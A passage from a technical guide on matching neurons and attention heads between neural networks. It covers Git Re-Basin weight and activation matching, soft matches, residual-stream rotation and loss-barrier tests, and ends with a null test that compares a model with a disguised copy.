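*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) proposes three ways to match neurons, developed for merging two models by averaging their weights. The simplest runs both models on the same inputs and compares activations. Let Z_A and Z_B hold the activations of one layer in each model, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. The method finds the permutation matrix P that minimises the squared distance between Z_A and PZ_B. This is the Procrustes fit with permutations in place of rotations, and is equivalent to solving the assignment problem for the similarity matrix Z_AZ_Bᵀ. Each layer can be matched separately.

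Rescaling can make this method pair the wrong neurons. Suppose two neurons have activation patterns with a cosine of 0.5 between them, and the patterns have lengths 1 and 10 in model A but 10 and 1 in model B. The correct pairing has a total inner product of 1·10 + 10·1 = 20, while the wrong one has 0.5·(1·1 + 10·10) = 50.5. Using correlations instead of inner products avoids this error because multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive factor doesn't change its correlations. Ainsworth and colleagues found that correlations worked equally well in their experiments. In SwiGLU layers, a neuron's sign is also arbitrary, so the absolute value of the correlation is the better measure.

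The method needs much less data than fitting a rotation. With 10,000 independent tokens, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the largest among 14,336 is about 0.04, so a true partner with a correlation of 0.3 is easy to identify. Neurons that rarely activate need more text, and the method can't match a neuron that never activates on the text used.

### Match neurons by their weights

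Weight matching needs no data. Write A₁, A₂, … for model A's weight matrices and B₁, B₂, … for model B's. With one hidden layer, the similarity matrix is

S = A₁B₁ᵀ + A₂ᵀB₂,

which adds the inner product of two neurons' incoming weights to that of their outgoing weights. For the small networks A and B from the first section, S = [[6, 6], [4, 1]]. Swapping B's neurons gives 6 + 4 = 10, and leaving them in place gives 6 + 1 = 7, so the method correctly swaps them. The distance between the networks falls only from 4 to 3.16, because the neurons still have different scales. Balancing each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights removes the rest. It is best to do this before matching, since large weights also dominate these inner products.

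A network with several hidden layers is harder. The incoming weights of a neuron in the second hidden layer follow the order of the neurons in the first, so an analyst can't compare them without knowing how the first layer matches. The total similarity for L weight matrices is

⟨A₁, P₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₂, P₂B₂P₁ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨A_L, B_LP_{L−1}ᵀ⟩,

where P_ℓ reorders hidden layer ℓ of model B and ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Most terms contain two unknown permutations. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that maximising this sum is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers, and that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best one (assuming, as most computer scientists believe, that P ≠ NP).

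Their algorithm therefore improves one layer at a time:

1. Start with every P_ℓ equal to the identity.
2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. For each one, hold the other permutations fixed and solve the assignment problem for S = A_ℓP_{ℓ−1}B_ℓᵀ + A_{ℓ+1}ᵀP_{ℓ+1}B_{ℓ+1}.
3. Repeat until the permutations stop changing.

No step can lower the total similarity, and there are finitely many permutations, so the algorithm terminates. On one GPU, it took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, 33 seconds for the image classifier ResNet50, and 194 seconds for a ResNet20 made 32 times wider. In a few tests on a randomly reordered model, it recovered the exact permutation in three or four passes.

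Several passes are necessary because later layers can reveal that an earlier match was wrong. Ainsworth and colleagues illustrate this with two networks without activation functions, given here for ε = 0.01:

| | First weights | Middle weights | Last weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1.01) | [[1, 0], [0, 0.01]] | (1, 0) | x |
| B | (1, 1.01) | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] | (0, 1) | 1.01x |

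Matching from input to output, using only the weights that lead into each layer, leaves the neurons in both hidden layers in their original order, because the two models' first weights are identical. But A sends its signal through the first neuron of each hidden layer, and B sends it through the second. Swapping the neurons in both of B's hidden layers lowers the similarity of the first weights from 2.0201 to 2.02 but raises the similarity of the other weights from 0.01 to 2. A single pass can also give a poor match in large networks. When Ainsworth and colleagues averaged two matched ResNet50 models, the averaged model's accuracy was about 7% after a single pass of the matching algorithm and 51% after the algorithm had converged.

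Even a good match leaves most of the difference between the weights of separately trained models. *C2M3* (Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues) matched five ResNet20 classifiers trained from different random weights. Matching raised the cosine similarity between two models' weights from about 0.12 to about 0.31. For weight vectors of equal length, that increase removes only about a fifth of the squared distance between them.

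### Learn the permutations from the loss

The third method in *Git Re-Basin* searches for the reordering of B that gives the lowest loss when averaged with A. A permutation can't change gradually, so ordinary gradient descent doesn't apply. The method instead keeps an extra set of weights, θ̃, that can take any value, and starts it at A's weights. Each training step then has three parts:

1. Use weight matching to find the reordering of B closest to θ̃.
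2. Average this reordered B with A, and compute the loss of the average on a batch of training data.
3. Compute the gradient as if θ̃ itself had been in the average, and update θ̃.

Since θ̃ starts at A's weights, the first reordering is the ordinary weight-matching solution, and training can improve on it. Ainsworth and colleagues found that this method gave the best merged models by a small margin but took by far the most computation. The method optimizes for merging, and two neurons can average well without playing the same role in their own models, so the extra computation is hard to justify for a diff, where the analyst wants to know which neurons correspond.

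### Soft matches

A soft match lets one neuron correspond partly to several others. The entries of P can then be nonnegative fractions, and each row and column adds up to 1. Optimal transport gives each neuron a fixed amount of mass and moves A's mass to B's neurons so that the total difference between matched neurons, weighted by the mass moved, is as small as possible. Singh and Jaggi used this approach to merge models in 2020. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the version comparing activations becomes their activation matching when all neurons have equal mass and the objective has no term that encourages spreading it.

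The Sinkhorn algorithm computes a soft match from a cost matrix C. It starts from the entries exp(−Cᵢⱼ/τ), then alternately divides each row and each column by its sum until all the sums are 1. A higher temperature τ spreads the match more evenly. For a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ in the three-neuron example, the better pairing costs 8 and the other 26. The algorithm gives the better pairing a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−9/τ)), which is 0.73 at τ = 9 and 0.99 at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, the match becomes an ordinary permutation.

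Every step of this calculation is differentiable, so gradient descent can train the soft match. Guerrero-Peña and colleagues did this in 2023 with a method called Sinkhorn re-basin. Tran and colleagues report that the method works poorly with residual connections because it optimises each layer independently.

Applying a soft match to the weights is not a parameter symmetry. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If a soft match replaces each neuron's weights with the average of the two neurons' weights, both incoming weights become zero, and so does the output. For a diff, soft matches are therefore more useful for diagnosing how well neurons match than for transforming the weights. A row spread over several entries shows that a neuron has no clear partner. The analyst can still reorder the weights with a permutation. Soft matches can also compare layers of different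 widths, where no one-to-one pairing exists.

Crisostomi and colleagues use soft matches only as intermediate steps. Their method uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which computes the gradient of the total similarity with respect to all the permutations at once. It then solves one assignment problem per layer to find the permutation best aligned with this gradient, and moves part of the way towards it. The method doesn't depend on a random layer order, so it gives the same result every time. Matching two ResNet20 models took between 33 seconds and 6 minutes, depending on their width, compared with between a quarter of a second and one minute for the layer-by-layer algorithm.

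| Method | Data | Computation | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | Text on which the neurons respond | One run of each model, one assignment per layer | The residual streams aren't aligned yet |
| Weight matching, layer by layer | None | Repeated assignments | Suitable text is missing, or many neurons rarely respond |
| Frank–Wolfe | None | Slower, all layers together | The result has to be reproducible, or there are several models |
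| Learned permutations | Training data and loss | A training run with weight matching at each step | The aim is to merge the models |
| Sinkhorn or optimal transport | None, or text for activation costs | Repeated normalisation, plus training if learned | Many neurons lack a clear partner, or the widths differ |

### In a transformer, align the residual streams first

In a transformer, a feed-forward neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both vectors in the coordinates of the residual stream. If model B is a copy of model A with its residual stream rotated by a matrix Q, each of these vectors w becomes Qw. In a stream of width 4,096, the cosine between w and a random rotation of w is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.016. A neuron's true partner therefore has no higher a cosine on average than the others, and the best match among 14,336 unrelated neurons has a cosine of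 about 0.06. Weight matching would return a nearly random order, even though the two models compute the same function.

The analyst should therefore fold the normalisation layers and rotate one stream onto the other before comparing weights. This also makes matching much easier. In a standard transformer, feed-forward neurons in different layers are connected only through the stream. Once the rotation is fixed, each layer's match depends on a single unknown permutation, as in a network with one hidden layer, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one exactly. The hard part of the joint problem is then choosing the rotation.

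The analyst can also match neurons by their activations, which don't depend on the rotation. The matched neurons' weight vectors can then be added as pairs to the Procrustes fit, after which the analyst matches the neurons again by weight. If a neuron has the same partner by activation and by weight, two kinds of evidence support the match.

For SwiGLU layers, the similarity between two neurons should not depend on the free sign and scale of their up and down weights. The product of the cosine between their up weights and the cosine between their down weights meets this requirement, because reversing one neuron's up and down weights flips the sign of both cosines and leaves the product unchanged. The full similarity is this product plus the cosine between their gate weights, whose sign is not free.

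### Match attention heads in two stages

Matching heads by their raw query and key weights fails even when the streams are aligned, because each head has its own arbitrary coordinates. Tran and colleagues first match whole heads using quantities that don't depend on those coordinates, then align the coordinates within each matched pair.

In the first stage, the cost of pairing head i of model A with head j of model B is

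Cᵢⱼ = ‖QKᵢ − QK′ⱼ‖² + ‖OVᵢ − OV′ⱼ‖²,

where QK and OV are the heads' QK and OV products, the prime marks model B, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the best pairing. There is no need to compute these large products in full, because expanding the square leaves inner products such as

⟨QKᵢ, QK′ⱼ⟩ = tr(W_QW_Q′ᵀ · W_K′W_Kᵀ),

which involve only matrices as wide as the head.

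Tran and colleagues also subtract the mean of each row of the QK product, noting that softmax ignores a constant added to all scores. This is safe for LayerNorm models with folded gains and offsets, where the subtracted part has no effect. In an RMSNorm model, it discards a small part of what the head computes, and the result depends on the choice of axes, so it is better to skip the step.

With RoPE, equal QK products aren't enough to show that two heads match, so a stricter cost would compare the matrices Cₖ and Dₖ for each coordinate pair. In grouped-query attention, heads can move only with their group. The analyst can solve a small assignment problem for the query heads in each pair of groups, then use the resulting costs to match the groups.

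The second stage fits the map inside each pair of heads. For queries and keys, it minimises

‖W_Q − SW_Q′‖² + ‖W_K − S⁻ᵀW_K′‖²

over the matrices S that the architecture permits. Without RoPE, S can be any invertible matrix. The method first finds the best orthogonal S, which is a Procrustes fit based on W_QW_Q′ᵀ + W_KW_K′ᵀ, and then improves it by gradient descent. It aligns values and outputs in the same way, with a matrix T of their own.

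Orthogonal matrices aren't enough because they can't enlarge the queries while shrinking the keys, or the reverse. For example, a head with one dimension that reads a single number might have a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 in model A, and weights of 6 and 1 in model B. Both products are 6, so the heads behave identically. The only orthogonal choices for S are 1 and −1, and the better one, 1, leaves a squared error of 16 + 4 = 20. With S = 1/3, B's weights become 2 and 3, and the error is zero.

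With RoPE, the fit splits into a separate problem for each coordinate pair, with one angle and one scale. A formula gives the best angle for any given scale, so only the scale needs a numerical search, which is quick because it has a single variable.

Tran and colleagues tested both stages on six-layer transformers that classified images or text and had four heads per layer. They gave each of several copies of a model a new random first attention layer and trained only that layer. They then measured the loss barrier between copies, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between their weights, and the corresponding barrier for accuracy.

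Four heads have only 24 possible orders, so the researchers could try them all, applying the second stage each time. On a scale where 0 is the loss barrier of the best order and 100 is the loss barrier without alignment, the order from the first stage scored between 2.4 and 4.8. The next table shows how much the second stage contributes, with the barrier as a percentage of the barrier without alignment. The percentages are given as a range of averages over four datasets and two kinds of position encoding.

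| Alignment | Loss barrier | Accuracy barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Heads matched, coordinates not aligned | 62–91% | 41–96% |
| Heads matched, orthogonal maps only | 10–16% | 10–16% |
| Full method | 7–11% | 7–11% |

Matching the heads alone removes little of the barrier, and orthogonal maps account for most of the improvement. Matching these copies is much easier than matching two separately trained models, because the copies shared all their other layers and therefore the same residual stream. Real models also have many more heads, and even eight heads can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

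An analyst who compares the heads' QK and OV products can stop once the heads are matched, since the maps S and T don't change these products. The second stage, aligning the coordinates, is necessary for comparing individual weights, or for comparing queries, keys and values coordinate by coordinate.

### When the algorithm stops too early

Improving one layer at a time can stop at a match that is not the best one. Consider two ReLU networks with two hidden layers of two neurons each:

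| | First weights | Middle weights | Last weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | [[3, 0], [0, 3]] | (1, 2) |
| B | (2, 1) | [[3, 0], [0, 3]] | (2, 1) |

B is A with the neurons swapped in both hidden layers, and both networks compute 15·ReLU(x). The total similarity is 26 if we leave B as it is, 9 if we swap the neurons in only one hidden layer, and 28 if we swap them in both. The algorithm starts from the identity and changes one layer at a time. Either swap lowers the similarity, so it stops. The diff then shows four weight differences, even though the networks compute the same function.

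In larger networks, the random order in which the algorithm processes the layers can affect which match it finds. Crisostomi and colleagues ran the *Git Re-Basin* algorithm with nine random seeds on each of three pairs of image classifiers. For the least stable pair, the training accuracy of the averaged model ranged from 62% to 71%. It is therefore worth running the algorithm several times, keeping the match with the highest total similarity, and marking the neurons whose partners change between runs. The Frank–Wolfe method gives the same answer every time, but that answer can also be a local optimum.

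### Neurons without a unique partner

The Hungarian algorithm matches every neuron to a partner, even when no good match exists. Suppose two duplicate neurons in model A together contribute what a single neuron contributes in model B, and B's spare neuron is silent. One of the duplicates must then be matched to the silent neuron, and any diff of the matched weights will show a change there even if the models compute the same function.

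If both models have a pair of near-duplicate neurons, the two ways of pairing them fit almost equally well, and a tiny change in the weights can change which one is chosen. This has little effect on the diff of the weights, since the neurons are nearly interchangeable. It matters more if the analyst wants to follow a particular neuron from one model to the other.

The margin of a match is how much the total cost rises when we forbid that pair and solve the assignment problem again. In the three-neuron example, forbidding the match between a₃ and b₃ raises the cost from 8 to 38, and forbidding the one between a₁ and b₂ raises it to 26. The larger the margin, the more we can trust the match. A margin near zero means that another partner would do almost as well. Computing every margin is slow in a wide layer, and comparing each neuron's best and second-best similarity is a faster substitute.

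A neuron's counterpart can also be in a different layer. Ainsworth and colleagues construct two networks, each with two hidden layers, that solve the same classification task. For inputs between −1 and 1, both compute −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂). Network A cuts off x₂ at zero in its first hidden layer and x₁ in its second. Network B does this in the opposite order, so no reordering within layers can match these neurons.

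### Matches that don't close

If an analyst matches three models in pairs, a neuron mapped from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A should return to its starting position, but it may not. Crisostomi and colleagues matched three models with *Git Re-Basin* and applied the three permutations in turn. Each model ended up at a distance of about 41 from its original weights instead of 0. Even with two models, the match from A to B may not be the reverse of the match from B to A.

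Local optima can cause this, but it can also happen when every pairwise match is the best possible. Suppose each model has two neurons whose incoming weights are unit vectors pointing in opposite directions:

| Model | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 180° |
| B | 60° | 240° |
| C | 120° | 300° |

The best match between any two models pairs neurons that are 60° apart, for a total squared distance of 2, compared with 6 for the alternative. A's first neuron, at 0°, matches B's neuron at 60°, which matches C's neuron at 120°, which matches A's second neuron, at 180°. In this example, the models have no consistent correspondence, even though each pairwise match is the best by a wide margin.

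Crisostomi and colleagues enforce consistency by matching every model to a shared reference order, which they call the universe. If P_A, P_B and P_C map from the universe to the three models, the match from A to B is P_BP_Aᵀ. Going round the cycle gives

P_AP_Cᵀ · P_CP_Bᵀ · P_BP_Aᵀ = I,

because the neighbouring factors cancel. The matches then close by construction, but this doesn't make each of them more accurate. In the example with angles, one of the three pairs of models has to accept the worse match, and the total squared distance rises from 6 to 10. A similar problem occurred with three public ResNet50 models, where Crisostomi and colleagues attribute a poor merging result to one pair that was hard to match.

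Using one of the models as the reference also makes the matches consistent, but the result then depends on which model the analyst chooses. For several fine-tunes of one base model, the base is the natural choice.

An analyst comparing only two models can still use cycles as a check. They can match A to B and B to A in separate runs, or add a third model trained with another seed, and see which neurons return to their starting positions. If the matches were random, only about one neuron per layer would return. But a closed cycle doesn't prove that the matches are right. In the example where the algorithm stops too early, it leaves the neurons in place in both directions, so every neuron returns even though every match is wrong.

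## Test the alignment by interpolating between the models

A matching algorithm returns an alignment even when the two models have little in common, so the analyst needs to check it. One way is to average model A's weights with those of the aligned model B and measure the loss of the averaged model. If neuron 7 has the same role in both models, the averaged neuron keeps that role, but otherwise averaging mixes two different roles and the loss usually rises.

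### The loss barrier

Let L(θ) be a model's average loss on a test set. The points on the straight line between two weight settings are λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B, with λ between 0 and 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the interpolated loss of the endpoints:

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ of [L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B)].

The expression in brackets is zero at both ends of the line, so the barrier can't be negative. If the barrier between two trained models is about zero, they are linearly mode connected.

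An older definition subtracts the plain average of the two endpoint losses. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) use it for error rates in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, and Ainsworth and colleagues use it for losses. The two definitions agree when both models have the same loss. But if the losses are 1 and 3 and the loss rises evenly from one model to the other, the formula above gives 0 and the older one gives 3 − 2 = 1.

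### Interpolate networks A and B

On the input (−1, 1), the small networks A and B from the first section both output 2. In the next table, the loss is the squared difference between a network's output on this input and 2. In all three cases, the midpoint (λ = ½) has the highest loss on the line.

| Alignment of B | Function at the midpoint | Output at (−1, 1) | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5·ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) + ReLU(1.5x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 4 |
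| Neurons reordered | 4·ReLU(x₁) + 2.25·ReLU(x₂) | 2.25 | 0.0625 |
| Neurons reordered and rescaled | 3·ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) | 2 | 0 |

Without alignment, each averaged neuron mixes x₁ with x₂, and both neurons output zero on this input. Reordering the neurons undoes this mixing but leaves their scales different in the two models. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights are r times as large in one model as in the other, and its outgoing weights r times as small, the midpoint multiplies its contribution by (2 + r + 1/r)/4. This factor is 1.125 for r = 2 and about 3 for r = 10. An analyst who skips the rescaling step could mistake the resulting barrier for evidence that the neurons are wrongly matched.

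For real models, the analyst computes the loss at a few dozen points on the line, with test data that was not used in the alignment. Frankle and colleagues used 30 points and counted an error rate increase of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

The aligned model B's loss is also a useful check, because a parameter symmetry can't change it. Any change beyond rounding error indicates a mistake, such as a transformation inside a head that RoPE doesn't permit. Theus and colleagues report that soft permutations often improved the averaged model but generally changed the function of the aligned one. When that function changes, a low barrier is only weak evidence about the original model B.

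### Copies of one network

Frankle and colleagues wanted to know how soon in training the random order of the data stops affecting which solution a network reaches. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random changes to the images. Then they measured the error along the straight line between the two copies' final weights.

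When they made the copies before any training, only a small network for recognising handwritten digits was connected. For all the larger networks, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though the copies had the same starting weights. When they split the copies later, the barrier disappeared:

| Network | Images | Share of training before the split |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
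| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that split later also train separately for less time, which alone could explain the result. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full run after the split. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

A fine-tune splits from its base after the base has finished training, so the two often have almost no barrier without any alignment. In that case, the test can't show that an alignment is good. Near a minimum, the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix H. If δ is the difference between two weight settings in the bowl, then

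L(midpoint) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)) = −⅛·δᵀHδ.

The right side is never positive, because H has no negative eigenvalues at a minimum. Two models in the same bowl therefore have no barrier between them, even if their neurons are poorly matched. For related models, the test is more useful for rejecting an alignment. If a fitted alignment raises the barrier, the analyst should use no alignment.

### Networks trained separately

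In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, the evidence included a statistical test that found no difference between the barriers separating independently trained models and those separating randomly reordered copies of a single model. Ainsworth and colleagues object that this similarity doesn't show that reordering can remove the barriers between independently trained models.

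*Git Re-Basin* found that, after matching, there was no barrier between separately trained networks for handwritten digits, or between ResNet20 models trained separately on CIFAR-10, provided the ResNets were wide enough. A barrier remained between ResNet20 models of the standard width. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, matching removed 67% of the barrier.

Width may help because a neuron in a wide layer is more likely to have a close counterpart in the other model. Ainsworth and colleagues leave open whether their algorithms miss good permutations in narrow networks or whether narrow networks differ by something other than a permutation. There are too many permutations to try them all, so a barrier that remains after alignment doesn't disprove the conjecture.

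The amount of training also matters. Ainsworth and colleagues couldn't remove the barrier between models early in training, and it disappeared only gradually as training continued. But they note that Benzing and colleagues removed the barrier between two networks at initialisation with a permutation found at the end of training. A good permutation can therefore exist before a matching algorithm can find it. Ainsworth and colleagues also reported failures with unusual learning rates and with VGG networks trained on handwritten digits.

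Lim and colleagues built networks with fewer symmetries. One design fixed some of each neuron's weights at constant values, in a different pattern for each neuron, so that swapping neurons changes the function. When trained separately, these networks were linearly connected without any alignment. This is good evidence that symmetries cause much of the barrier in ordinary networks. But the fixed weights are the same in every network, which also keeps the networks closer together, so the missing symmetries may not explain the whole effect.

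### Transformers also need a rotation

Theus and colleagues tested alignment on separately trained transformers. They trained vision transformers, with 6 layers, 8 heads and a residual stream of width 256, from four random seeds on each of two image datasets. They also trained one pair of small GPT-2 models, with 6 layers and a residual stream of width 512, on a collection of books. To align the models, they converted LayerNorm to RMSNorm, then matched the neurons and heads in each layer and used one orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream.

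The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, stream rotated | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The two learned methods differ only in how they transform the residual stream, so comparing them isolates the effect of the rotation. Reordering the stream's coordinates left a barrier in all three cases, while rotating them removed it for the vision models and cut it by about three quarters for GPT-2, from 1.57 to 0.41. That is still a substantial barrier for a language model. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a barrier of 0.41 multiplies the perplexity by about 1.5, compared with 4.8 for the original barrier.

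Learned matching starts from the weight-matching solution. At each step, it averages the models with a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6, computes the loss of the average on training data, and adjusts the permutations and the rotation to reduce it. Theus and colleagues needed one or two passes through the data from this starting point. When they started from the identity, a barrier remained after 15 passes.

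This procedure minimises almost the same quantity that the barrier test measures, so the barrier is no longer an independent check of the alignment. The procedure can't retrain the model because it only applies permutations and rotations. In the vision models, the rotation has 256·255/2 = 32,640 free parameters, about 1% of the number of weights in the attention and feed-forward layers. Like learned permutations, though, a learned rotation can make the models average well without matching the features that truly correspond. An analyst who uses learned matching for a diff should therefore also check the match another way, such as by comparing when matched neurons are active on new text.

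Theus and colleagues found that the learned permutations were essentially the same as those from weight matching, and that nearly all the improvement came from the rotation. Most of the angles in the change to the rotation were below 45°, which they call minor. But if the angles were spread evenly up to 45° in both directions, the distance r used in the earlier decision procedure would be 0.32, where 0 is no rotation and about 1 is a random one. A change that large would alter many entries in a diff of the weights, so two alignments that start from the same match can still produce quite different diffs.

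### A negative result on larger datasets

Tran and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In their head-matching experiment, they retrained only the first attention layer of each copy. They also replaced larger parts with random weights and retrained those parts with everything else frozen. When they did this to all the attention and feed-forward blocks, the aligned copies were connected on small datasets but not on ImageNet or three large text datasets, even after extensive searches over head orders and seeds.

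The table gives results for the averaged models on three of the large datasets.

| Parts replaced and retrained | WikiText-103, loss | One Billion Word, loss | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 3.73 | 1.01 | 84.2% |
| First attention and feed-forward blocks | 3.77 | 1.05 | 82.2% |
| All attention layers | 3.75 | 1.05 | 70.7% |
| All attention and feed-forward blocks | 5.18 | 4.18 | 29.8% |

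Before averaging, the ImageNet models in the last row had an accuracy of 85.2%.

This seems to contradict Theus and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Theus and colleagues | Tran and colleagues, last row |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that differ between the models | All | Attention and feed-forward blocks |
| Residual stream | One rotation | No rotation described |
| Coordinates inside heads | Not aligned separately | Aligned |
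| Information used for the alignment | Weights, then the training loss | Weights only |
| Largest language model | 6 layers, width 512 | 12 layers, width 768 |

The frozen weights make the missing rotation a weaker explanation than it first appears. If they included the embeddings, as the description implies, both models have the same embeddings. The only rotation that leaves a full set of embeddings unchanged is the identity, so the residual stream already starts in the same axes in both models. A fitted rotation could still bring some of the later layers closer together, but only by moving the embeddings apart.

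The difference in fitting methods probably matters more. Tran and colleagues use only the weights, so the comparable GPT-2 result from Theus and colleagues is 1.57, not 0.41. Neither group therefore connects fully retrained language models by weight matching alone, and neither tries learned rotations on the large datasets, so the two papers differ less in their results than in the conclusions they draw.

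Tran and colleagues suggest that larger models and datasets make the loss landscape too complex for linear connectivity. They also note that nobody can prove that a given match is the best one, so the experiments show only that this method didn't find a connection. Whether or not one exists, someone diffing two separately trained language models has the same practical problem, because no published method in these experiments aligned such models without leaving a clear barrier.

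### Barriers with other causes

A high barrier can remain even when the neurons are correctly matched. One cause is that averaging weakens the signal. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum has variance s² in both models, and the two sums have correlation ρ across inputs. In the first layer, the averaged neuron's sum is the average of the two, and its variance is

s²·(1 + ρ)/2.

If two units have equal variance and a correlation of 0.4, their average keeps 70% of that variance. Later layers receive the weakened signal and may weaken it further. If ten layers each kept 70%, less than 3% of the variance would be left.

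This variance collapse is especially harmful in networks with BatchNorm, a layer that normalises each neuron using a mean and variance recorded during training. These values don't fit the averaged network, so Ainsworth and colleagues recommend running that network on some data to record new ones. REPAIR, a method Jordan and colleagues published in 2022, corrects the same problem by resetting the statistics of the averaged network's neurons. If the barrier mostly disappears after such a correction, its main cause was the scale of the activations, not a wrong match.

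LayerNorm and RMSNorm recompute their statistics for every input, and Ainsworth and colleagues merged networks with LayerNorm without this difficulty. But these layers restore the size of the whole vector, not of each neuron's activation, so some activations can still be weakened in a transformer.

The architecture can also prevent a good alignment from being written into the weights. *Debugging ReBasin*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes this problem from poor matching. It first applies the alignment maps to the activations while the models run, which avoids the restrictions on the weights. It then adds those restrictions one at a time and measures how much each one reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the main obstacle for narrow ResNets was that a single alignment of the residual stream has to work at several positions in the network. This is one possible explanation for the effect of width in *Git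 Re-Basin*.

In a diff, this kind of barrier suggests a real difference between the models, so the analyst should keep the single alignment and record the positions where it fits badly.

A barrier can even separate two networks that give identical outputs on all the data. Ainsworth and colleagues' counterexample, in which both networks compute −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂) for inputs between −1 and 1 but process x₁ and x₂ in opposite layers, is such a case. Each network has two hidden layers of two neurons, so there are only four ways to reorder one of them. The midpoints are easy to work out from the published weights:

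| Layers reordered in B | Output at the midpoint | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 for every input | 75% |
| Second only | −1 for every input | 75% |
| First only | −ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 75% |
| Both | −ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 75% |

The task is to recognise points with x₁ below zero and x₂ above zero, which make up a quarter of the inputs. Both original networks do this perfectly. One midpoint always outputs −1, so it misses all of these points. The other accepts every point with x₁ < x₂, which includes all the right points and as many wrong ones. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed these weights by hand and take the example as a sign that gradient descent favours solutions that can be connected. The example also shows that a barrier alone doesn't prove that two models behave differently.

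### What a zero barrier does not prove

Two aligned models can have a zero barrier and still compute different functions. One example is the variant of network B with an outgoing weight of 2.1 instead of 2. After reordering and balancing, the output at (−1, 1) changes smoothly from 2 to 2.1 along the line, and the loss never exceeds the interpolated loss, so the barrier is exactly zero. The diff should still report the change from 2 to 2.1.

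The barrier can also be zero when the models use different information. Suppose one network computes ReLU(x₁) and another computes ReLU(x₂), each with a single neuron, and x₁ equals x₂ in all the test data. Every network on the line between them computes ReLU(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂), which gives the same output on this data, so the barrier is zero. But on the input (1, 0), the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

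Testing on that input doesn't produce a barrier either. If the correct output is 1, the loss along the line is (1 − λ)², which is never above 1 − λ, the linear interpolation of the endpoint losses. The difference between the models appears only in the endpoint losses themselves, which are 0 and 1. The analyst therefore has to compare the models' outputs directly on inputs that distinguish between the possible explanations for their behaviour.

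Ainsworth and colleagues trained two ResNet20 models on different parts of CIFAR-100. One model's data had 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the other model's data had the reverse. After weight matching, a model made by averaging their weights had a lower test loss over all 100 classes than either original.

Measuring the loss barrier only on clean images can miss differences between models and their average that appear on noisy images. Tran and colleagues retrained only the first attention and feed-forward blocks of an ImageNet model and found that averaging barely changed the loss on clean images, from 0.689 to 0.693. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, however, the average had an accuracy of 22.5%, compared with 18.0% for the original models.

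A barrier between well-aligned models is often more informative than its absence. Lubana and colleagues studied image classifiers that rely on different cues, such as an object's shape or a misleading background feature, and argued that a lack of linear connectivity indicates that the models use different mechanisms. Juneja and colleagues found a similar pattern in text classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Classifiers with similar test losses fell into groups, with barriers between groups but not within them. The groups generalised differently to unusual sentences, and some relied more on simple word overlap than others.

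These classifiers were fine-tuned from the same base model, so a different neuron order probably doesn't explain the barriers between them. Fine-tunes of one base are usually connected, but these are an exception. An analyst who finds a barrier between two fine-tunes of the same base should check whether they solve the task differently before trying a more flexible alignment, which might hide that difference.

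## Run the diff with controls and interpret what remains

Interpolation tests only the alignment. Other steps in the diff, such as training a crosscoder or setting a threshold for what counts as a change, can produce their own false positives. The analyst can measure these by running the whole procedure on two models that compute the same function, where any difference it reports is a false positive.

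### Compare a model with a disguised copy

An unaltered copy makes this null test too easy, because all its coordinates already match the original's. The test should disguise the copy with the symmetries that the architecture permits:

1. **Prepare the copy.** Fold the normalisation gains into the weights of the model, then copy it.
2. **Disguise the copy.** Shuffle the neurons in every feed-forward layer, and shuffle the attention heads without splitting up groups that share keys and values. In SwiGLU layers, multiply each neuron's up weights by a random positive or negative factor and divide its down weights by the same factor. Apply a random invertible matrix to each head's values and its inverse to the outputs. With RoPE, give each query-key coordinate pair a random angle and scale. Then rotate the residual stream by a random orthogonal matrix and multiply it by a constant.
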